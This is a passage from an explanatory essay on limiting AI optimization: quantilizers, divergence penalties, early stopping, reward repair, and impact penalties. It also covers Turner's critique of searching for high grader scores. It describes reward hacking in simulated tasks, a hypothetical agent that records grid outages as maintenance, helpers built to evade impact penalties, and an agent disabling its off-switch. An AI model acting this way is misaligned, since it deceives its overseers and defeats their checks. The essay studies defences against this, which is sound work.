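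π(x) ≤ ρ(x) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all the options gives

Σ π(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ ρ(x) c(x)

The expected damage is at most 1/q times the reference's expected damage. The proof does not depend on which options are harmful, so designers only need to know that ordinary behaviour does tolerable damage on average. In the cauldron example, the expected damage equals this bound at every q in the table because the one harmful plan also has the highest score.

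The quantilizer has the highest average score of any policy that keeps to the same ceiling, because it gives the best option as much probability as the ceiling allows, then the next best, until it has used up all the probability. Designers who know nothing about the damage need the ceiling. If a policy made some option more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference, and all the damage lay in that option, the expected damage would rise more than tenfold.

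The quantilizer picks at random because a machine that always stood guard would make that plan 101 times as likely as it is among apprentices. Guarding is harmless, but designers who did not know that could promise only that the machine would do at most 101 times as much damage as the apprentices.

The bound doesn't show that quantilizing is worthwhile, because that depends on how much a full cauldron is worth. Moving from imitation to q = 0.1 raises the chance of a full cauldron by about 0.003 and the expected damage by 0.9, so it is worthwhile only if a full cauldron is worth about 300 units or more. Moving on to q = 0.01 is worthwhile only if a full cauldron is worth more than about 2,500. Below about 300, the best quantilizer is the imitator.

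When q is not too small, a quantilizer is easy to approximate. The machine draws 1,000 options from the reference, scores them and picks one of the best ten at random, which gives roughly q = 0.01. Best-of-n sampling is similar, but it always picks the highest-scoring of n draws. An option can win only if it turns up among those draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability, so the expected damage is at most n times the reference's. With n = 10 in the cauldron example, the damage is about 1, as for the quantilizer with q = 0.1, but the average score is only 0.9923. For a q of one in a billion, the machine would need billions of draws. It would have to search for good options instead, and designers would then need some other way to make sure the search stayed under the ceiling.

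LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A reply in Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem.

### What the score leaves out

Taylor's bound assumes that the hidden part of an option's value is a loss. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without that assumption. He splits true value into the score and a hidden part, and assumes that human demonstrations are adequate, meaning that the hidden part averages no worse than −k among them. A teacher may forget to mention a rule, but usually follows it. He then looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the hidden part turns out to be:

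| Limits on the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It can be arbitrarily bad, but not better than some known amount | Quantilizer |
| It can be arbitrarily good, but not worse than −c | Maximizer or imitator, depending on c and k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitator |

In the first row, if the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer is certain to achieve at least its average score minus k/q. The other rows differ because hidden gains can offset hidden losses in the average. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do a million units of hidden good and the other half do a million units of hidden harm. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look adequate, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the harmful half.

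The quantilizer does badly in the second row for the same reason. It only chooses from its top fraction, so an option outside that fraction could have a hidden gain large enough to keep the average loss at k, even if every option inside it has the full loss c. The quantilizer can then lose as much as a maximizer while scoring lower. The imitator still loses only k on average.

MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Such situations may not be rare, since small acts can have large effects years later and a very capable machine might be able to predict which acts turn out well. The reference would then contain huge harms offset by equally huge benefits, and a quantilizer could keep the harms without the benefits.

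Carey also tested the method in three simulated environments with deliberately faulty scores. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning. In the third, a pinball game, players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the true objective penalized this trick. Carey compared quantilizers with an imitator and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the faulty score.

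In all three environments, the reinforcement learner got a high score but a poor true result, and the quantilizers had better true results. With q = 0.01 the quantilizer clearly outperformed imitation at hopping, but larger values of q brought little improvement, and in the other two environments the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only the pinball game satisfied the conditions of the theorem, so the theorem does not cover hopping, where the quantilizer had its best result.

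The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring recorded attempts, so a small q also left them with little data. There were 3,835 attempts at hopping but only 380 pinball games, so the top 1 per cent of the pinball games was about four. The theorem assumes that the reference distribution is known exactly, whereas Carey's quantilizers had only samples from it and reproduced them imperfectly. His experiments are good evidence that a quantilizer is safer than maximizing a bad score, but weak evidence that it is better than copying people.

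### Setting q from the reliability of the objective

Designers can choose q according to how reliable the proxy is on ordinary options. Suppose the proxy score differs from true value by at most ε on average under the reference. That difference is never negative, so the quantilizer's bound applies to it as well, and its average under the quantilizer is at most ε/q. Therefore

average true value ≥ average score − ε/q

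A smaller q raises the score and loosens the guarantee. If scores under the reference are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is

1 − q/2 − ε/q

This is highest at q = √(2ε):

| Average error ε | Best q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

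To justify a q ten times smaller, the proxy must be a hundred times more accurate. Designers can estimate ε by measuring the true value of options drawn from the reference but not used to train the proxy. With 10,000 such options and errors between 0 and 1, a standard statistical bound adds a margin of about 0.012 at 95 per cent confidence. A measured error of 0.008 plus this margin would justify q = 0.2. This is a version of the intermediate position on extremity, because the limit loosens as designers learn more about the objective.

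The quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring options, although the highest scores are often errors, because excluding them would not improve its guarantee. If designers excluded the top 1 per cent and sampled from the next 9 per cent, each remaining option would be 11 times as likely as under the reference, so the guarantee would be worse. Sampling from the next 10 per cent instead would restore the tenfold ceiling but lower the average score from 0.95 to 0.94. The average error ε doesn't show where the errors are, and in the worst case they lie in whatever band the machine samples from.

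Designers who do know something about the errors can do better. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the options with the very highest scores were worth almost nothing on average, so a designer who knew this would avoid them. A designer who knew exactly how value and error vary would not need randomness, because they could calculate which score has the highest expected value and always choose an option with that score. But a small mistake about the tails, which are the hardest part of a distribution to observe, can change the answer a great deal.

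Aouad and colleagues derived a divergence limit of roughly log M nats for a reward model trained on M comparisons, which also suggests how small q should be. The divergence of best-of-n is a little under log n, so n should not be much larger than M. By analogy, a quantilizer's q should not be much smaller than 1/M, at least for the light-tailed rewards that their theory assumes.

### KL and chi-squared penalties

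Engineers who train models more often use a penalty on divergence than a ceiling on probabilities. The policy earns its score minus a multiple of its distance from the reference, and the choice of distance matters a great deal. An earlier example raised the probability of one output from 0.000001 to 0.01. The KL divergence of that change is only about 0.08 nats. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ [π(x) − ρ(x)]² / ρ(x)

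and for the same change it is about 100. The output has become 10,000 times as likely. KL uses the logarithm of this ratio, which is about 9.2, and multiplies it by the small new probability. Chi-squared uses the ratio itself.

A fair comparison gives each measure the same budget. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9. Suppose an option with a reference probability of one in a million does a million units of damage, so that the expected damage under the reference is 1. The table shows how likely a policy can make that option if it stays within each limit:

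| Limit on the policy | Highest probability of the option | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| No option more than 10 times as likely | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 0.003 | 3,000 |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats | 0.20 | 200,000 |

How well each limit protects depends on how damage is distributed under the reference. A ceiling on the ratio works if the average damage is small. A chi-squared limit works only if the spread is small too, because it lets expected damage rise by as much as √χ² times the standard deviation, which is 3 × 1,000 in this case. A KL limit protects well only if large damage is extremely improbable, as in a light-tailed distribution. If either divergence is used as a penalty instead of a limit, it sets no ceiling, because a machine will diverge by any amount that gains it enough score.

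*Correlated Proxies* recommends penalising the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures because its bound on the loss, given earlier, depends on that divergence. In its experiments, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on individual actions. The experiments covered realistic settings in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and RLHF. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewards average speed, and a controlled car can hack it by refusing to join the motorway, which leaves the cars behind it stuck on the slip road.

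Occupancy measures can't be computed directly in settings this large, so the experiments estimate the divergence using a second network trained to distinguish states the new policy visits from states the base policy visits. The penalty's accuracy therefore depends on that network. Its benefit also depends on the base policy, since the theory guarantees an improvement only if the proxy and true rewards are correlated under that policy.

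Penalties of this kind measure an option's danger by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the reference. They penalize a rare option even if it is excellent, but not an ordinary option that is harmful.

### Stopping early

Early stopping limits how long a machine optimizes, but it is usually hard to know when to stop without measuring the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a stopping rule that requires only a bound on how wrong the proxy is.

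They explain this geometrically. An occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action, so it is a point in a space with many dimensions. The points that correspond to possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Expected reward rises steadily across this solid in one direction, and the directions for the true reward and the proxy differ by an angle θ. While the policy is inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can only slide along it, which may lower the true reward.

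The stopping rule follows from this picture. Let φ be the angle between the policy's current step and the proxy's direction. The proxy gains reward in proportion to cos φ for each unit of distance. In the worst case, the true reward's direction lies a further θ away from the step. It then falls as soon as φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, so the machine should stop when

cos φ < sin θ

If designers believe the proxy is at most 30 degrees off, they should stop when its gain per unit of distance drops below half the maximum. If they believe it is at most 10 degrees off, they can continue until the gain drops below about 17 per cent of the maximum.

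Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with an unrelated one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

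The rule gives up so much reward because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle θ. When it stops optimization, only one of the possible true rewards is about to fall, and most of the others would keep rising. The loss is smaller when θ is small. If the real angle is larger than designers assumed, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy may do as badly as one that never stopped. Designers can estimate θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. With expert judgements, they could also look directly for the point where the true reward starts to fall, as Khalaf and colleagues do with HedgeTune.

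The rule lets a policy move any distance from its starting point in the proxy's own direction, so it does not treat distance itself as a danger. The danger comes when constraints force the policy to move in some other direction to raise its score further. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of a machine that uses up its spare resources and begins to sacrifice what the score omits.

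### Goldilocks' Law

After their theorem on how much information a safe objective needs, Marklund and colleagues give a more encouraging result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under what they call Goldilocks' Law, even a very poorly informed proxy can be useful if it is optimized by just the right amount.

The machine starts from P₀, which chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, and picks the distribution P that maximizes

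λ × (expected proxy score) − KL(P‖P₀)

where λ is the optimization pressure. The theorem holds for any limit on the information in the proxy, however few bits it allows. There is always some proxy within that limit, and some λ above zero, for which the machine does better than the contemporary value, the level people can expect without it. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies must not always be equally good in the actual environment.

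The reason is the same as for Wahi's two proxies, where the covariance between proxy score and true reward determined whether the first optimization helped or harmed. Optimizing a proxy with any positive covariance under P₀ helps at first, even if it would eventually lead to ruin. Wahi's proxy B does harm from the start, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem guarantees only that a good proxy exists.

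The result gives no method for finding the right amount of pressure, and the improvement may be tiny. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats regularization towards a base policy and early stopping as the two common ways to limit pressure, and interprets both as limits on how much the machine learns about its environment. It adds that such limits reduce the value a system can produce. The law needs a limit because a proxy with few bits of information can rank some familiar choices correctly but not everything a capable machine could bring about. It does not assume that unfamiliar solutions are bad in themselves.

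### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a threshold. Satisficing seems a natural way to avoid extremes, since a machine that needs only a good enough result has no obvious reason to flood a workshop.

The threshold does not prevent this. If it is 0.99, all five cauldron plans qualify, including the flood, and the definition does not determine which one the machine will choose. If it is 0.999, only the flood qualifies. A satisficer that needs more certainty than ordinary plans can offer must take extreme steps to get it. A machine that picks at random among options within a fixed margin of the highest score has the same problem. With a margin of 0.001, it can only choose the flood.

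If a satisficer takes the first adequate plan it finds, its safety depends on the order in which it searches. An order that begins with familiar plans is effectively a reference distribution.

MIRI also objects that a satisficer might build a maximizer. Maximizing is an effective way to reach almost any threshold, so a satisficer can accept a plan that delegates the work to a maximizer. A quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very rare in the reference. If apprentices would build a maximizer once in a billion nights, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in a hundred million. But this protection depends on the reference. Software engineers train optimizers every day, so a quantilizer based on a record of their behaviour might treat building a maximizer as ordinary.

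Quantilizing limits how much more likely any extreme solution can become, wherever it falls on the scale, whereas satisficing relies on the assumption that extreme solutions appear only near the top.

### Harm that the reference already contains

All the limits based on a reference do little to prevent harm that the reference already contains. If apprentices flooded the workshop on one night in ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would flood it every night. Expected damage would rise from 100 for the apprentices to 1,000 for the quantilizer, a tenfold increase that the bound still allows.

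Wahi's model with five possible outputs shows the same difference. Under proxy A the overrated outputs are rare, and under proxy B the overrated output is the most common one. A quantilizer gives these average true rewards:

| q | True reward, proxy A | True reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0 |

With proxy A and q = 0.2, the quantilizer does better than the Boltzmann optimizer in the earlier calculation, which reached about 0.67 at best. It excludes the two common, mediocre outputs, and the ceiling limits the two overrated ones to at most a fifth of the probability. With proxy B, whose high scores all belong to bad options, it always produces the worthless output when q is 0.5 or less, and no choice of q fixes the problem.

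Designers can sometimes improve the available options. If the workshop had a float valve that closed when the cauldron was full, many ordinary plans would score nearly as high as the flood, and a quantilizer would probably find one of them. This approach depends on people correctly predicting that a safe, high-scoring plan exists and is easy to reach.

### Repeated choices

The bound weakens when a quantilizer makes many choices in a row. With q = 0.1, each choice can be up to 10 times as likely as under the reference, so a particular sequence of five choices can be up to 100,000 times as likely.

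If the damage adds up from one step to the next, this does not matter. Each step does at most 10 times its ordinary damage, so the total is at most 10 times the ordinary total. The larger factor applies when the damage depends on a combination of choices that are each harmless. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, with both equally common under the reference. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. No decision can be more than twice as likely as usual, yet the right sequence of trades could produce any program that fits in the record, including a hostile AI. Independent quantilizing would be very unlikely to produce such a sequence, so the example shows only that it is unsafe to assume in general that damage adds up.

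One solution is to quantilize the whole sequence as a single choice. Suppose a machine names two numbers between 0 and 1 and its score is their sum. The reference makes every pair equally likely. With q = 1/8, quantilizing each number separately means choosing both at random between 0.875 and 1. The average score is 1.875, but each of those pairs is 64 times as likely as under the reference. Quantilizing the pair means choosing at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Each pair is then at most 8 times as likely as under the reference, and the average score falls to about 1.67.

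To keep the overall factor at 10, each step in a long sequence can depart very little from the reference. Over five equal steps, q can be no smaller than about 0.63 at each step. For the machine that makes one decision a minute for eight hours, q can be no smaller than about 0.995, so each decision can discard only the worst half per cent of ordinary behaviour. A machine that planned the whole night at once could use its tenfold allowance where it helped most, but it would need a score and a reference for complete plans, including its responses to whatever happened along the way.

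### An imitator as the reference

The reference is usually a model that predicts what a person would do. Cohen and colleagues' warning about staying close to such a predictor rests on simple arithmetic.

A careful predictor averages over many hypotheses about the person. One might be that the person will behave as in the records until something unprecedented happens, and will then do whatever gets the highest score. The records can't contradict this hypothesis, so the predictor must give it some weight. If the weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the predictor gives every sequence of actions at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. A machine that behaves exactly as the hypothesis describes therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most 100 bits over its whole life. Over a million actions, that is at most 0.0001 bits an action, so even a limit this tight on KL divergence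 would hardly restrict the machine.

A quantilizer that chose its entire future in one step with q = 0.1 would avoid this problem, because it could make the behaviour at most ten times as likely, and 10 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is still negligible. A quantilizer that chose step by step could overcome a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in 31 steps, by gaining up to a factor of ten at each step.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The reference would then assign no probability to an action that the person would not take under some plausible hypothesis about them, instead of averaging that hypothesis with others that allow the action. This makes the machine cautious in situations the records don't cover, where it will often have to ask for help.

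A very accurate predictor can leave a quantilizer with almost nothing to choose from. If a certain apprentice always pours four buckets, the predictor gives that plan a probability close to 1. When a quantilizer does have a range of plans, that range may come mostly from the predictor's uncertainty and not from variety in the person's behaviour. A distribution over many different apprentices avoids this problem, but it also includes the careless ones.

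### Good solutions that the limit rules out

These limits apply equally to good and bad solutions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and human play as its reference would make AlphaGo's one-in-10,000 move against Lee Sedol at most one time in 100. If researchers would propose a particular cure for a disease one time in a trillion, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a trillion to choose it reliably. The guarantee then allows a trillion times the ordinary damage. A quantilizer can't choose an option that the reference never produces, whatever the value of q.

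MIRI acknowledges that quantilization reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems. It mentions that a variant from Taylor's paper, targeted-impact quantilization, might recover some of the benefits. Designers specify a restricted domain in which the machine must have little impact, and the guarantee covers only that domain. A machine designing drugs might search freely among molecules but keep to ordinary behaviour when dealing with people and computer networks. The variant assumes that designers know which domains are dangerous, which the original guarantee did not require.

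The reference can also change over time. Suppose laboratory tests and clinical trials show that an unusual drug is safe, and doctors begin to prescribe it. Prescribing it then becomes ordinary behaviour, and a quantilizer that uses up-to-date records can recommend it with a modest q. People would still have to discover the first such drug by other means, or accept a much looser limit while a machine searched for it.

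## Remedies that repair the objective or change how it is used

Designers can work on the objective instead of limiting how far a machine departs from familiar solutions. They can forbid the bad solutions they know about, learn what the objective leaves out, hedge between several candidate objectives, or penalize change in general as a substitute for whatever is missing. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks the problem starts earlier, with the decision to have a machine search for whatever an evaluator scores highest.

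### Forbidding one solution at a time

The simplest repair is a prohibition, and Yudkowsky's cauldron story shows how prohibitions tend to fail. The makers forbid the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material, which still permits the intended job, since four ordinary buckets weigh about 40 kilograms. But the rule covers only what the machine itself moves, and every extra litre still raises the score, so the machine uses its 50 kilograms to build helpers that flood the workshop. If the makers then count everything the helpers move, the machine can open a valve on the water main. It moves only the handle, which weighs a few hundred grams, and the pressure in the pipe pushes the water out.

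Prohibiting some options leaves the scores of the others unchanged. Options that resemble the forbidden ones usually have similar scores, so the new highest-scoring option is likely to closely resemble the old one. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy.

Designers therefore need one prohibition for each bad option that outscores the best acceptable one. In the earlier example with five cauldron plans, they need only one, against flooding. The machine then stands guard all night and harms nobody. But one is enough only because flooding is listed as a single plan. A capable machine might have 10,000 slightly different ways to flood a workshop. A rule against leaving more than a litre of water on the floor would exclude them all, but only because it adds the feature that the objective left out, which means the designers have repaired the objective.

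*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes the same point about its coding agent for an electricity grid. Designers can rule out any failure they have identified, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. If the company forbade the agent to loosen safety limits or edit the simulator, the agent might start recording outages as planned maintenance.

Testing a patch on a weak machine can hide the problem, because the machine has few alternatives to the plan its makers have just forbidden. The patch seems to work, and Yudkowsky warns that people who rely on such tests will wrongly believe they have learned to handle these failures.

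### Learning a correction from comparisons

Instead of guessing what the objective omits, designers can try to learn it from people's judgements. The usual method learns a whole reward function from scratch, which takes many judgements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which first appeared in October 2025, keeps the proxy that the designers wrote and learns only a correction to add to it. The procedure repeats four steps:

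1. Train a policy on the current score, which at first is the proxy alone.
2. Record some runs of that policy and some runs of a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask people which run they prefer in each pair.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far, add it to the original proxy, and start again.

Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method prefers some over others. If the proxy ranked a pair correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero for both runs. If the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, the method tries to lower the worse run's score rather than raise the better one's. This makes sense when the proxy's mistakes are mostly overestimates, and the paper argues that most known cases of reward hacking are of that kind. The two preferences fade as answers accumulate, so the method can still improve a proxy with other faults.

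The paper gives an example in which this is very efficient. A machine has n options, the proxy ranks a bad one first and the best one second, and the reference policy always picks a mediocre one. A single comparison between the bad option and the mediocre one lowers the bad one's score, and the machine moves on to the best. If people compared random pairs, they would need n/2 comparisons on average to reach one that included the bad option, or 500 for 1,000 options. This efficiency depends on only one overrated option ranking above the best. If there were 50, and correcting one did not help correct the others, the procedure would need 50 rounds, just as the makers of the cauldron machine would need 50 prohibitions. The procedure has an advantage over prohibitions because a learned correction can generalize from one bad option to similar ones.

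The experiments used four simulated tasks with known faults:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road | 361 |
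| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

The comparison counts are squares because the method compares every run of one policy with every run of the other. The 361 comparisons in the traffic task come from only 19 runs of each policy.

Over nine repetitions of each experiment, the method was significantly better than every rival at some stage in every task except traffic, where it did about as well as learning from scratch. No rival was significantly better at any stage once the comparisons began. Repair did better than a rival that optimized the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, even though the experimenters used the true reward to choose that rival's best settings. This is evidence for the misspecification explanation, though this test favours repair because the reference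 policies were deliberately mediocre. The repaired policies outperformed the references in all four tasks. Replacing the reference with a randomly initialized policy made little difference, so the method needs the reference for contrast and not as a model of good behaviour.

Learning from scratch failed in the tomato task. After about 1,800 comparisons, the machine received the learned reward for entering any square with a tomato, but the true reward only for the first visit, so it stayed on a single tomato's square.

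Repair can stop too early. If the machine finds an option better than the reference, people's answers agree with the proxy and the correction stops changing, even if the proxy underrates a still better option. The paper proves that a version of the method ends up at least as good as the reference once the policy stops changing, but the proof assumes that people's answers contain no mistakes and follow a particular rule. All the answers in the experiments came from a simulation that used the true reward. In the tomato task, performance fell when the experimenters made the answers noisier, so that accuracy on a pair previously labelled correctly 90 per cent of the time fell to 75 per cent. The method also failed there when the starting proxy was random, because the proxy contained nothing worth repairing.

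When the experimenters trained new policies for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. A repair that is good enough at one level of optimization pressure can therefore fail at a higher one. The paper suggests training new policies for as many steps as the repair used.

### Continuing to learn while the system acts

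Marklund and colleagues proved that a safe objective may need an enormous amount of information, but their proof assumes that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. They propose instead to update the objective while the agent acts. The designers could comment on the agent's behavior, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it might learn some of what the designers want directly from its surroundings.

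In the earlier example of a million separate lists of outcomes, the designers would need to describe only one list if the agent could ask after finding out which one it faced. That would take about 2.33 bits instead of 2.3 million. The reduction is largest when a huge number of situations are possible but only a few ever arise, which is also where the theorem is most discouraging.

Marklund and colleagues have not tested the idea, and they leave it to future work to establish when it would prevent a catastrophe. It differs from the common practice of training a system, stopping early and deploying it with fixed parameters. It also requires answers to arrive before the harm becomes irreversible. For example, an agent would need an answer about loosening the grid's safety limits before doing so.

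Asking also requires the agent to recognize its own uncertainty. The smile-maximizer has no reason to ask whether a molecular face counts as a smile if its learned rule confidently classifies it as one. And if the agent cares about its current objective as it stands, any answer that would change that objective is an obstacle. Designers would have to build an agent that treats its current objective as a guess about what they want.

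### Acting on the worst plausible objective

An agent that treats its objective as a guess can keep several guesses and choose the option whose lowest score among them is highest. If the candidate objectives are U₁ to Uₘ, it chooses the x that maximizes

min [U₁(x), U₂(x), …, Uₘ(x)]

A surgical machine might learn from records of surgeons removing tumours with scalpels, each with a score for how few cancer cells remained. Two objectives fit these records. Objective A counts only the removal of cancer cells, and objective B also counts the patient's health afterwards. The records hardly distinguish them, because surgeons try to keep their patients alive. The machine now has two new options, a laser and a bath of acid that dissolves the patient along with the tumour:

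| Option | Score under A | Score under B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Acid | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The machine chooses the laser. Neither option appears in the records, so distance from familiar surgery cannot explain the choice. The candidates give the laser nearly the same score but give the acid very different scores. A machine that maximized the average score instead would choose the acid if it were more than about 99.5 per cent sure of A.

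The rule can make the machine just as cautious about familiar solutions. Suppose surgeons often amputate a limb to be certain of removing a tumour, and amputation scores 98 under A but only 40 under B, which gives weight to the use of the limb. The machine then chooses the laser instead. This applies the intermediate position on extremity, because the machine's caution depends on the information it has about value.

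Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a similar rule in 2017. In their example, designers write a score for a robot with grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later encounters lava, which the score does not cover. Their method treats the score as evidence about what the designers wanted in the situations they had considered. Many possible objectives fit that evidence, and some of them penalize lava heavily, so a robot that plans for the worst of them goes around it. In simulations, this robot mostly avoided the lava, while one that optimized the score as written did not.

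The protection depends on whether the candidate models make independent errors. If five models each overrate a certain bad option one time in 100, and their errors are independent, all five will overrate it one time in ten billion. But models trained on the same records tend to have the same omissions. If none of them counts the patient's survival, using five is no safer than using one, and the system will still choose the acid.

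Including too many candidates causes the opposite problem. If designers add an objective C that rates any operation by a machine at −2,000 and doing nothing at 0, the machine will do nothing, unless another candidate gives inaction a score below −2,000. Designers can exclude C only if they have evidence against it. The most useful evidence is an answer about an option on which the candidates disagree, so this rule works well with an agent that asks questions, because the agent can use it to choose what to ask.

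### Penalizing changes to the world

Designers who cannot list the features their objective leaves out may still assume that large changes to the world would make most of those features worse. An impact penalty lowers the machine's score the more it changes the world, so it serves as a rough substitute for the missing features.

Counting every changed variable equally would make a moved chair as serious as a broken one. In attainable utility preservation, which Turner proposed with Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, the penalty measures changes in what the machine could achieve. The designers choose N auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the machine estimates how well it could pursue each of them. In its simplest form, the adjusted score of an action a in state s is

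R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the ordinary score, Qᵢ is the most the machine could expect to gain on auxiliary goal i after an action, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the cauldron workshop, the auxiliary goals might be moving timber, lighting the forge and stacking barrels. If the machine does nothing, it could get 10 on each. Pouring four buckets changes these values by 0.1 on average. Flooding the workshop lowers them to 2, 0 and 4, an average change of 8. Flooding beats pouring by only 0.0099 on the ordinary score, so any λ above about 0.00125 makes pouring four buckets better. If doing nothing scores 0, pouring stays better than doing nothing until λ reaches 9.9. A wide range of settings therefore works, even though the designers never mention the floor.

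The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. It would be large for a machine that seized all the computers in the world to compute digits of pi, because the machine could then achieve far more on almost any goal. Relative reachability, a measure that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, counts only losses. It estimates how easily the machine could reach each possible state of the world and penalizes the average decline in reachability. Breaking a vase incurs a larger penalty than moving it, because no action restores a broken vase.

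Both proposals depend on the choice of baseline, as one of Krakovna's test worlds shows. A machine earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is the world in which the machine never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the machine can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive. With that baseline, relative reachability avoided the side effects in these small test worlds without interfering with events that should have gone ahead.

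Turner and his colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in similar grid worlds, and random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent most of the damage. In one world, the agent could disable its own off-switch, and the penalty discouraged this because staying on would have increased what it could achieve. A 2020 test used SafeLife, a larger environment derived from Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns grow and collapse by themselves. A single random auxiliary goal let the agent complete its tasks with modest overhead and avoid many but not all of the side effects.

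These results come from simulations in which the agent had little ability to get round the penalty. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described how a more capable agent might do so. It could build a helper that pursues the main goal without restraint and also holds the agent back, so that the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals never changes. The penalty would then stay near zero while the helper transformed the world, which is the same problem as in the cauldron story, except that the limit is on influence instead of weight.

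The penalty also treats good changes like bad ones. A machine that discovered a cure would probably also become better at many other things, and it would be penalized for that. Some odd solutions, such as the clay-lined cauldron, also cause little change.

### Turner's argument against searching for high scores

In late 2022 Turner argued that these repairs address a problem designers create for themselves. In many proposals for safe AI, one part of a system suggests plans and another, the grader, scores them. If the first part aims only for high scores, it looks for any plan that gets one, including plans that exploit the grader's mistakes. This doesn't require physical tampering. The grader could be an abstract question, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after long thought, and a powerful search would look for plans that would fool Einstein.

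He illustrates this with two versions of a child whose mother wants him to work hard and behave well. The first child cares about working hard, while the second cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first. Then the second child notices that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. Much later, he finds that a strange sequence of symbols on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first child never looks for such a sequence, because it has nothing to do with working hard.

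Turner thinks the problem goes beyond a slightly inaccurate proxy. Two people obsessed with diamonds might disagree about whether pink or white ones are best, but both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, whereas a machine obsessed with evaluations of diamonds would not. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand a search as intelligent as the grader itself.

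The largest error among the plans a machine compares depends heavily on how many it compares. With the heavy-tailed error from earlier, which is never below 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the largest error is typically about 1.7 among three plans and about 113 among a million. With a normal error that has a standard deviation of 1, the figures are 0.8 and 4.8. Turner notes that people usually consider a handful of plans and choose one that seems good, without searching for the one they would rate highest. He expects that a sensible agent, knowing that an exhaustive search would turn up plans that fool it, would avoid such a search for its own reasons. He accepts that it could still make mistakes. One correspondent imagined the hard-working child asking a friend to perform brain surgery on him to improve his concentration. Turner agreed that this was possible but replied that the child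 would not be seeking out his own errors.

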